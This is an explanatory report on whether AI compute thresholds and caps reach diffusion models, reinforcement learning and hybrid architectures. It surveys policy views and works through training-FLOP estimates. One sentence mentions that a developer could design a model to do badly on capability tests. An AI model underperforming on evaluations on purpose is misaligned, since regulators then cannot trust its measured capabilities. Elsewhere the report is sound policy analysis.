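# Whether compute caps can reach diffusion models, reinforcement learning and other alternatives to the transformer language model

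## What compute limits count, and what "non-transformer" means

A compute limit regulates an artificial intelligence model according to how much arithmetic its developer used to train it. Governments have set these limits at between 10^23 and 10^26 operations, and the treaty proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews go as low as 10^21. Compute limits are attractive partly because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins and calculate it before anyone uses the model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that an outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. They also point to experiments in which more training compute went with better performance.

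Much of that experience comes from large language models built on the transformer, a network design that relates every part of its input to every other part through a step called attention. Image generators, game-playing programs and some newer language models differ from these models in some way. Algorithms also improve, so developers need less arithmetic each year for the same result. It is therefore unclear whether a compute limit set for transformer language models can cover other systems, and how long it will stay useful even for those models.

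### Operations, parameters and passes

Compute limits count floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, in the number format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole of training. Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure, FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chips running for a week.

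In practice it would occupy more chips, because chips are idle much of the time while they wait for data. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, recommends assuming that chips reach 30 per cent of their advertised speed on large language models. At that speed, the number of chips would be closer to 180,000.

A neural network consists of many adjustable numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, called its architecture. In a forward pass, a computer takes an input such as a sentence or an image and works through the network's layers to produce an output. The network handles the input as tokens, each a word fragment or image patch. In a plain layer, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass requires about two FLOP per parameter per token.

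The rule of thumb has exceptions. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across a whole image and so uses each parameter many times. For such networks, Epoch AI recommends counting connections instead of parameters. Transformers can be exceptions too. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), halving the width of the patches that make up each image gave four times as many patches and at least four times as many operations, but hardly changed the number of parameters.

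Training adds a second computation, the backward pass. After the forward pass, the computer measures the error in the output, then works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change to reduce it. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because each layer needs two large multiplications instead of one. For a layer with N inputs, M outputs and a batch of B examples, the forward pass multiplies the inputs by an N × M table of parameters, which takes about 2NMB operations. The backward pass takes about 2NMB operations to calculate how each parameter affects the error, and another 2NMB to calculate how each of the layer's inputs affects it. The computer needs the second result to correct the previous layer, whose outputs are this layer's inputs.

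Updating the parameters adds little computation. Epoch AI's *Backward-forward FLOP ratio* puts the update at 2 operations per parameter under the simplest rule and about 18 under Adam, a common but more elaborate rule. The computer performs the update once per batch, however many examples the batch holds. The ratio of backward to forward computation can fall to 1:1 if nearly all the computation is in the first layer, which has no earlier layer to correct, and it can rise to 3:1 with very small batches. Epoch's measurements on small test networks agreed, after corrections for operations that the logging software had miscounted. For deep networks with large batches, the ratio is close to 2:1.

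A training step therefore takes about as much compute as three forward passes. The derivation doesn't depend on the network being a transformer, and Peebles and Xie use the same factor of three for their image generators.

### Thresholds and caps

Two different kinds of rule use such totals. The first is a threshold, which triggers duties. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models, those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Above this threshold, the law presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones. The European Commission explains that the provider must then notify it within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider may still train and sell the model. It may also argue that the model lacks such capabilities despite exceeding the threshold, and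 the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties. Heim and Koessler favour using compute this way, as a first filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention, but they consider it too crude for deciding which safeguards the model needs.

A cap prohibits training runs above a set amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The treaty would also set a threshold at 10^22 FLOP, and developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for runs between that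 threshold and the cap.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is below the EU's presumption threshold, but the draft treaty would prohibit anyone from training another model at that scale.

Errors also do more harm under a cap. A provider whose harmless model crosses the EU threshold has to do some paperwork and make its case, whereas the treaty would prevent the same model from being built. Scher and colleagues accept this because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

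Other rules cover hardware. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reporting for computing clusters above a certain speed, as well as for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The draft treaty would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100 chips (a successor to the A100), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. These rules apply to how much an owner could compute, regardless of what the owner trains.

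### Architecture, objective and training signal

People who doubt the reach of compute limits often ask about "non-transformer architectures such as diffusion models". This phrase conflates choices that developers make separately. The architecture may be a transformer, a U-Net (a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again) or a state-space model (which reads a sequence in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size). The training objective is the task the network is trained to do, such as predicting the next token of a text or removing noise from a picture. For the training signal, developers can correct the network against a fixed dataset, or let it act and score the result. Diffusion is a training objective and reinforcement learning is a kind of training signal, and developers today often use transformers for both.

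(The American "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025 concerned the spread of technology. It was an export control on advanced chips and on the parameters of certain closed models, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* explains, and the Commerce Department announced its rescission that May.)

To train a diffusion model on images, a developer takes a picture, mixes in a random amount of noise and has the network predict what the noise was. To generate a picture, the computer starts from pure noise and has the network remove a little of it at a time until an image remains. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who presented theirs as the first diffusion models to produce high-quality images, write the noisy picture as

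x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t runs from 1 to 1,000. Training minimises the squared difference between ε and the network's guess. The formula gives the noisy picture at any step directly, so each picture in a batch needs only one randomly chosen t, one forward pass and one backward pass. Generating a picture takes 1,000 forward passes, which are not part of training.

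The experiments show that objective and architecture can vary independently. Ho and colleagues compared several objectives using a U-Net, though one that already had some attention. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, dropping the weights that the theory attaches to different noise levels lowered their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 13.51 to 3.17. FID is a statistical distance between generated and real images, and lower is better.

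Peebles and Xie kept the task of removing noise and nearly all the training settings of an earlier U-Net model, but replaced the U-Net with a transformer. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, their largest model reached an FID (a measure of image quality where lower is better) of 2.27, compared with 3.60 for the best earlier diffusion model. They concluded that the U-Net's special structure was "not crucial".

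*Summer-22B* (2026), which documents the training of a video generator, reports that the field has largely converged on diffusion transformers, including OpenAI's Sora. The book *Generative Models* (2026) lists recent versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion under the same design. "Non-transformer" is therefore the wrong description for most large video generators. Diffusion models can also use other networks. The survey *Efficient Diffusion Models* (2024) includes an image generator called DiM, which removes noise with a state-space network.

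Diffusion is also used for text. Noise can't be added to words as it is to pixels, so the developer hides some of the words instead. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how a model called iLLaDA is trained. The developer draws a random fraction between 0 and 1, replaces about that share of the tokens with blanks, and trains the network to fill them in. The network is an ordinary transformer. *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explains how iLLaDA's predecessor, LLaDA, writes. It starts with only blanks, predicts the whole text at once, blanks out the guesses it is least confident in, and repeats with fewer blanks each time. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters.

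Some language models depart from the transformer without using diffusion. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents a family with few attention layers, which are demanding during text generation because each new token has to draw on a store that grows with the text. The designers replaced them mostly with Mamba-2 layers, a state-space type whose memory stays the same size. Of the 52 layers in the smallest model, Nemotron 3 Nano, 23 are Mamba-2 layers and only 6 use attention, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). The other 23 are mixture-of-experts layers, each with 128 sub-networks, of which only a handful are used for any one token, plus one that is always on.

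The model has 31.6 billion parameters, but only 3.5 billion are active for a given token, so only those count. Multiplying two FLOP per active parameter by three, to include the backward pass, and then by the 25 trillion training tokens gives roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. This leaves out some smaller computations, such as the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, but the calculation is otherwise the same as for a transformer.

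In reinforcement learning (RL) the developer has no fixed set of right answers for the network to copy. The network, or agent, plays a game or writes an answer and receives a score; training then changes the parameters so that the choices behind good scores become more probable, and the agent tries again. In the simplest version, each choice shifts the parameters in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇ log p

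where R is the score of the attempt, b is the average score, and ∇ log p is the direction of change that makes the choice more probable. An attempt with an above-average score thus makes its own choices more likely, and one with a below-average score makes them less likely. Each attempt, known as a rollout, takes forward passes before any backward pass can begin. Here, in contrast to diffusion, generating is part of training.

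DeepMind's AlphaZero used reinforcement learning to train a convolutional network, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Developers of language models now use reinforcement learning with transformers. They first train the model to predict text, then have it write answers and reward those that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. DeepSeek-R1 went through this second stage. It is debatable whether a legal compute total should include that stage. A recital of the EU AI Act includes the later stages of training, while Heim and Koessler would count only the initial training.

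| System | Architecture | Objective | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net image model (Ho, Jain and Abbeel's, 2020) | Convolutional U-Net with some attention | Predict the added noise | Fixed images |
| Diffusion transformer for video (Sora) | Transformer | Remove noise | Fixed videos |
| Diffusion language model (iLLaDA) | Transformer | Fill in hidden tokens | Fixed text |
| Hybrid language model (Nemotron 3 Nano, base version) | Mostly state-space and mixture-of-experts layers, six attention layers | Predict the next token | Fixed text |
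| Game-playing agent (AlphaZero) | Convolutional network | Find moves that win | Results of its own games |
| Language model with further RL (DeepSeek-R1) | Transformer | Predict the next token, then write answers that score well | Fixed text, then reward |

The definition of training compute does not refer to any of these choices, and a developer can in principle count the operations for each of the six systems. But Heim and Koessler tie compute directly to capability only "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and the six systems differ in both.

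## The main views on how far compute limits reach

Writers on AI policy disagree about how much it matters that compute tracks capability only within one architecture and one training method. Heim and Koessler consider this flaw tolerable in a first filter. Critics expect the limits to fail once developers change their designs, and some would regulate companies instead of models. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would keep a compute limit but set it very low and also restrict research into better algorithms.

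### Compute as a first filter

An addition or multiplication is the same step in a convolutional network as in a transformer, so a regulator can apply one threshold to both. Heim and Koessler advise the EU to make the count more general by writing "operations" instead of "floating-point operations", because developers may one day train with whole numbers.

Measuring training compute helps a regulator only if compute is related to risk. Heim and Koessler connect the two in three steps. Models trained with more compute predict unseen data with less error, models with less error tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm, partly because more people come to rely on them. None of these steps is exact. On some tasks, larger models did worse for a while, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and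 how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

Supporters of compute limits defend compute as the measure because the alternatives look worse. Testing a model's capabilities comes closer to measuring risk, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Results also shift when the questions are slightly reworded, and a developer could pick favourable tests or design a model to do badly on them. Another candidate is effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms by estimating how much compute older ones would have needed to reach the same performance. Researchers haven't agreed on which performance to measure, and publishing the figure could expose a company's algorithmic progress. Regulators could also use the number of users, but they would learn it only after release.

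Training compute is harder to game. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold but keeps the same architecture and algorithm gets a weaker and therefore less risky model. A developer with a better algorithm gets the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress, not evasion, and expect regulators to revise the threshold in response.

Compute also tracks cost. At the chip rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, not counting salaries and experiments, so thresholds at those levels spare most start-ups and universities. They compare compute thresholds with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The user count helps the regulator decide which platforms to examine, though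 it doesn't show that a platform is harmful. They conclude that the cruder the measure, the less expensive and less definitive the duties attached to it should be.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute might stop indicating risk altogether if developers abandoned deep learning for a new design, or if the initial training run came to matter less. They expect any such change to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust. They also expect fine-tuning and similar additions after the main run to improve models, but not enough for a small model to skip several generations. However, they cite estimates that such additions can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

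For specialised systems, they propose that a threshold makes sense only if more compute reliably brings more risk in that field. They doubt that it does for biological tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. Data quality matters more for these tools than for general-purpose models, and they need about 100 times less compute, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover a great many developers. By the same reasoning, a special threshold for image generators would need evidence that larger training runs make them more dangerous.

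The European Commission bases its case for the 10^25 threshold on how poorly the most advanced models are understood. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper critical of compute thresholds, quotes the Commission's explanation that the capabilities of models above the threshold are "not yet well enough understood". The figure approximated the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time. On this reasoning, the Commission needs to show only that models above 10^25 deserve a closer look, not that danger begins there.

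After Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill with a compute threshold in September 2024, the publication *Transformer* ran a more combative defence of such thresholds, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. The essay concentrates on "anticipated" risks, which no current model poses but a coming one might, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. It argues that new dangers should appear first in the language models with the most training compute, because those have consistently been the leading models. A government can therefore set the threshold just above the present generation, have developers test any model that crosses it, and raise it if the tests find nothing.

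The essay also argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. It acknowledges that newer models make a compute threshold harder to apply. OpenAI's o1, for example, learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and much of its ability comes from computation at the time of use. The essay's solution, which it concedes is "a bit of a fudge", is to count the compute used for reinforcement learning, and perhaps the compute during use, or to extend the law to any model that matches the abilities of those above the threshold.

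### Limits fitted to one way of building AI

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, makes the fullest case for the opposing view. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that a new architecture can make any threshold irrelevant. Convolutional networks changed how much performance a given amount of compute could produce in image recognition around 2012, and transformers did the same for language after 2017. A fixed threshold depends on predicting this relationship between compute and performance, and Hooker thinks it unlikely that predictions based on earlier designs would have held after such changes.

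Hooker expects more such breaks because current networks learn inefficiently. Developers usually show a network every training example the same number of times and adjust it to reduce its average error. The network learns common patterns early but takes far longer to learn rare ones, because they barely affect the average. Much of the extra compute in a larger model therefore goes into learning a small, unusual part of the data. An architecture that learned rare cases more directly might need much less compute.

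Hooker also points to small models that outperform larger ones without any change of architecture. On a public leaderboard for open language models, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. These comparisons concern parameters, not training compute, but her explanation applies to both. Developers now clean their data better, train small models on the answers of larger ones, and let models look up documents or work through a problem in steps. These techniques add little or nothing to the compute used to train the model itself.

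Hooker finds no scientific justification for thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations in any of the policies that use them. Researchers can forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but they forecast its practical abilities much less reliably. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have changed erratically. Many of the published trends also rest on fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training a model.

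A single threshold also affects some kinds of system more than others. Hooker groups well-known systems by field and finds that the largest training runs are overwhelmingly for language models, while models for vision, biology and image generation need far fewer operations. Multilingual models may be affected most because each added language requires more compute, so a developer serving many languages may cross a threshold that a rival working only in English avoids.

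Hooker also sees problems with setting a separate threshold for each field. President Biden's executive order had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequences. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold without clearly posing a new kind of risk. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters, had biological abilities even though biological sequences made up only a minority of its training data.

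Hooker proposes a relative threshold instead of a fixed one. The EU's threshold for risk of poverty works this way: it is 60 per cent of median income, so it moves as incomes change. Each year, AI regulators could examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures. They could compare general models with each other and specialised models with others of the same kind.

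Cohere makes much the same case in its policy paper, but it draws most of its technical argument from Hooker's essay, so the two aren't independent sources. As a developer, Cohere also has a stake in the rules, and two of its models, Aya 23 and Command R, are among Hooker's examples of small models that beat larger ones. Cohere says more than Hooker about the difference between capability and risk. It compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same wattage could power a refrigerator or run through a dangling live wire. A language model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes.

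Dinah van der Geest (2025) of ARTICLE 19, a human rights organisation, gives an example in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*. The Dutch tax authority used a tiny, simple program to flag suspected benefits fraud from details such as dual nationality and income. The authority pursued families for debts they didn't owe, some families were broken up, and some people killed themselves. No threshold based on training compute would have brought the program to a regulator's attention.

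Van der Geest believes that the next breakthroughs may also come from more efficient architectures or training methods. Her main example is DeepSeek-R1, which she says matches much larger models with significantly less compute. R1 is a transformer, so if she is right, a developer could undermine a compute threshold without abandoning transformers. She would still let regulators use compute as "one input among many", alongside capability tests and assessments of a system's effects on people.

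### Rules for developers or for capabilities

Another group of critics thinks that policymakers have chosen the wrong thing to regulate. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required safety plans from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI released o1 in the same month as the veto. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1 owed its advantage largely to reinforcement learning and to the time it spent on each question. Many people had expected OpenAI's next leading model to be a much larger version of GPT-4 instead. A much smaller version of o1, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

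Ball and Ramakrishnan infer that training compute is becoming a weaker guide to what a system can do. The same model performs better on many tasks if its operator gives it more time to think, which doesn't add to its training compute. They also expect leading developers to rely more on reinforcement learning methods that improve a model with much less compute than the initial training on text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that AI development was unusually easy to regulate while companies advanced mainly by enlarging that initial training. Companies needed scarce chips and energy that governments could track, and companies could roughly predict what a larger run would yield.

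The total itself becomes harder to define, too. When legislators first adopted thresholds, most experts assumed that about 99 per cent of training compute went into the initial run. By 2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent, and many expected that share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan list choices that a law would have to make:

- A developer may use one model to write training data for another. The law could include the computation that produced the data or leave it out.
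- Training runs often crash and restart from an earlier saved copy. The developer then performs some of the work twice.
- A new training technique may fail to improve the model. It still consumed compute.
- Future models may keep learning while people use them. If all use counted as training, the total would grow without any obvious end.
- A model above the threshold might discover a more efficient architecture, which the developer then uses to train a model below it. The law would have to say whether the second model inherits the first one's status.

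Ball and Ramakrishnan think each of these questions has several reasonable answers. They worry that American states might choose different ones, so that the same model would be covered by the law in one state but not in another. Companies would look for favourable ways to count compute, and regulators would use scarce staff to audit them, with no gain in safety. Updating the threshold regularly wouldn't fix this, because compute itself would keep getting worse as a measure.

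One remedy is to base the rules on what a model can do. In his veto message, Newsom asked whether regulators should evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of cost or computation. This approach is attractive because if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it hardly matters whether it is a diffusion model or a conventional one, or how much compute went into it. A capability rule would need no adjustment for new architectures and would apply to an unexpectedly capable small model as readily as to a large one.

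Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating models by their dangerous properties will be promising only once researchers can identify those properties with some confidence. Researchers currently disagree, for example, about how to measure deceptive behaviour and what experiments on it show. Dangerous properties would probably also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. They argue that one of the main purposes of regulation is to let the public and government gather evidence before the danger is clear, which a law can't do if it applies only after a dangerous capability appears.

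Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer. A company would come under the law once its annual spending on AI research, or on compute, passed a certain amount. This relies on the fact that the most advanced systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and, in the United States, come from five to ten companies. Under American financial and insurance law, regulators already supervise companies whose risky products change quickly. An AI company would keep its duties if it replaced transformers with something else, and those duties could cover matters that no test of a model would reveal, such as how the company protects its algorithmic secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff. The proposal excludes narrow systems, such as image classifiers.

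### A low cap and limits on research

The researchers at MIRI accept much of the criticism, including that better algorithms erode any fixed limit and that a new kind of AI could make it useless. But because they fear human extinction, they conclude that governments should control compute while they still can, and research too. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

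*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that the limit should apply to training. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it, so inspectors can find the training cluster much more easily than every small cluster running the model. Preventing the training run is also far easier than eliminating a dangerous model afterwards, because a government could never be sure that its rival had destroyed every copy.

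According to Barnett, the compute limit works as long as training an advanced model requires a large cluster that inspectors monitor, and any model a developer can train below the limit is harmless. More efficient algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute and smaller clusters, so governments must lower the limit and monitor those smaller clusters too. If progress continued until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible. A new, far more efficient paradigm could have the same result much sooner.

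Nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm, and Barnett rates both continued algorithmic progress and new paradigms as almost impossible to reverse. This is why Scher and colleagues combine the compute cap in their draft treaty with restrictions on research. They want to stop research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, while letting people keep using current systems. They believe the combination would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that new development methods could weaken it.

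Enforcing limits on research is harder than counting chips. Barnett suggests that governments keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He finds it somewhat reassuring that few people can advance the most capable systems, because a secret programme would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less. Barnett would still allow large computers to be used for narrow, safe training if monitors could verify what the chips were doing.

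### Where the views are compatible

Some of this disagreement disappears once it is clear what happens to a model that exceeds a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite Hooker when they call compute a very crude proxy, but they argue that she overlooks the limited role of thresholds in existing laws. Hooker and Cohere would keep compute as one measure among others. Ball and Ramakrishnan would reduce the role of rules about models without abolishing them, and one of their suggested triggers, annual spending on compute, still depends on how much computation a company buys.

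A government could therefore combine the proposals by using spending to choose which companies to supervise, training compute to choose which of their models to examine early, and capability tests to decide what safeguards each model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned around the time of the veto, is compatible with this approach. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that policymakers be able to change both what a threshold measures and where it is set. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might also treat compute as a sign of risk under existing law, even where no statute mentions it.

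A cap is harder to reconcile with the other views. Heim and Koessler want crude measures to trigger only light or reversible duties, and a cap is a prohibition, which is neither light nor reversible.

Nor does a second test rescue a filter from every mistake. It can clear a harmless model that exceeded the threshold, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never reach it. The European Commission can designate such a model, provided that someone notices it. How often a filter would miss one depends on five questions, and the same questions decide whether a cap could hold:

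1. Can the operations be counted? Heim and Koessler think that the exact method matters little while the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the details to decide which models the law covers. Hooker adds the case of a developer who trains several models separately and merges them afterwards.

2. Do the laws apply? Being able to count a video generator's operations achieves nothing if the law covers only general-purpose models and the generator isn't one.

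3. Does equal compute mean equal capability? Heim and Koessler claim this only for models that share an architecture and training algorithm. Hooker thinks that it often fails even among language models.

4. How fast does efficiency improve? If Heim and Koessler are right that change will be gradual, regulators can revise a threshold as they go. Hooker and Barnett both allow for a sudden jump, which could make a limit obsolete before anyone revises it.

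5. Can the line be moved in time, and in which direction? Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because smaller runs produce equally able models. They are also a reason to raise it, because they put able models within reach of more small developers, who would then bear the costs of regulation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. A regulator short of staff would want to raise the threshold as those numbers grew, while MIRI's researchers would want to lower it.

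## Counting the training compute of a diffusion model

Developers can count the operations used to train a diffusion model in the same two ways as for a language model. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes both methods. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them. Besides the 10^25 FLOP threshold, they contain a lower one of 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it generates language or turns text into images or video.

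### Two methods

The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips reach. If a developer adds chips partway through training, it applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

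The architecture method starts from the network:

C = number of full passes × operations per full pass

A full pass is one forward pass and one backward pass. For some language models, training compute is C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. D includes repeated data each time it is used. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

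The Commission's one diffusion example is an unnamed image generator with a billion parameters. According to its documentation, training took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50 per cent:

200,000 × 3,600 s × (3 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23. The calculation depends on the assumed utilisation, but not on the architecture or on diffusion. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical utilisation for large training runs. At 30 per cent, the total would be 6.5 × 10^22. The model exceeds 10^23 only if the chips ran at more than about 46 per cent of their peak speed. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture when it has enough information.

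Providers may use any method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent, and they must document their assumptions. Outsiders can rarely be that precise, because they don't have the provider's records of what its chips did and often have to guess. Even Epoch AI's estimates in the most reliable of its three confidence categories may be too high or too low by a factor of three.

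The Commission also counts all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer that switches to them may finish sooner, but the count stays the same. In the hardware method, H must therefore be the peak speed for the number format that the developer used. MedBERT is a medical language model whose developers reported using one chip for a week but didn't give the format or say whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. Epoch AI calculates that these missing details could change the estimate fourfold.

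Utilisation can be ambiguous too. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to the arithmetic. The Commission lets providers exclude this repetition, so a provider that includes it in U would report a third too much compute. The error would be 25 per cent of the reported figure, close to the permitted 30 per cent.

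### One noise level per training example

A diffusion model generates a picture in many steps, but training needs only one full pass for each picture in a batch, at a random noise level. If a picture comes up again, the computer draws a new noise level and runs another full pass. Diffusion language models follow the same pattern.

The count also doesn't depend on what the network predicts. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) compares the noise, the clean picture, and the "velocity", which combines the two, as targets. The choice can greatly affect picture quality, but training still takes one full pass per example, because the target only changes what the computer compares the output with.

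Generating a picture takes far more computation than training on one. Peebles and Xie used 250 steps per picture for their main measurements. Each step is a forward pass, and a full training pass takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so generating one picture took as much computation as training on about 83. Video models also typically need dozens of steps for a few seconds of footage, according to *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025). The computation used for generation counts toward the training total only if the developer uses the output for training.

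### Why the shortcut fails for images

The Commission offers C ≈ 6PD only for "some dense large language models based on the transformer architecture". In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. DiT-XL/2, the largest image generator that Peebles and Xie built, is a transformer with 675 million parameters, but the formula doesn't fit it in several ways. They trained it for 7 million steps on batches of 256 pictures, or about 1.8 billion pictures including repeats.

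It isn't obvious whether D should count pictures or image patches, which are the network's tokens. If D is the number of pictures, 6PD gives 7.3 × 10^18. Each picture has 256 patches, so counting patches raises the result to 1.9 × 10^21.

Peebles and Xie give a figure of 118.64 "Gflops", or billions of operations, for the forward pass. Multiplying by three for the full pass and by 1.8 billion pictures gives 6.4 × 10^20, a third of the previous result. Much of the gap comes from how operations are counted. Networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Some researchers count this multiply-add as one operation, but Epoch AI counts it as two, to match how chip makers usually report speed.

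The network's dimensions show that the published "Gflops" for DiT-XL/2 count each multiply-add as one operation. A standard transformer layer that represents each patch as d numbers has about 12d² parameters that act on every patch. DiT-XL/2 has 28 layers and a width d of 1,152, so about 446 million parameters are each used in one multiply-add for each of the 256 patches, or 114 billion multiply-adds in total. Comparing every pair of patches in the attention step adds 2 × 256² × 1,152 × 28, or about 4 billion. The sum is close to the published figure of 118.6 billion. *PixelDiT* (2025), which presents a later image generator, lists the same model at 238 billion operations, about twice as many. Counting each multiply-add as two operations gives a corrected training total of 1.3 × 10^21 operations.

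| Method for DiT-XL/2 | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6PD, with D as pictures | 7.3 × 10^18 |
| 6PD, with D as patches | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| Published figure per pass, multiply-add counted as one | 6.4 × 10^20 |
| Published figure per pass, multiply-add counted as two | 1.3 × 10^21 |

The patch version of 6PD is still almost 50% too high, because about a third of the parameters account for very little of the computation. They convert the noise level and the picture's label into adjustments for each layer, and they run once per picture instead of once per patch. Peebles and Xie also tested a version that handled this information differently. It had only 449 million parameters but took slightly more computation per pass. Using 449 million as the parameter count in 6PD gives 1.2 × 10^21, close to the count from the dimensions.

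10^23 is nearly 80 times the training compute of DiT-XL/2, so none of these mistakes would change the model's legal position. A much larger mistake, multiplying by the 1,000 noise levels used in training, would give 1.3 × 10^24, which exceeds even the draft treaty's cap of 10^24.

Resolution also affects training compute. Peebles and Xie trained another model of the same size on pictures with twice the width and height. It saw fewer than half as many pictures, but each had four times as many patches, and training took 2.4 × 10^21 operations, nearly twice as many as before. Counting only pictures would wrongly suggest that this model took less compute. The image generator PixelFlow, which works directly on pixels instead of a compressed version of the picture, has almost exactly as many parameters as DiT-XL/2. *PixelDiT* lists it at 5,818 billion operations, about 24 times as many as DiT-XL/2.

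The shortcut underestimates compute for long inputs because it leaves out the comparisons that attention makes between tokens. In a standard transformer where every token can attend to every other, comparing T tokens takes about T/(6d) times as much computation as applying the parameters. In DiT-XL/2 the ratio is under 4 per cent. Most language models let a token attend only to earlier ones, which halves the ratio to T/(12d).

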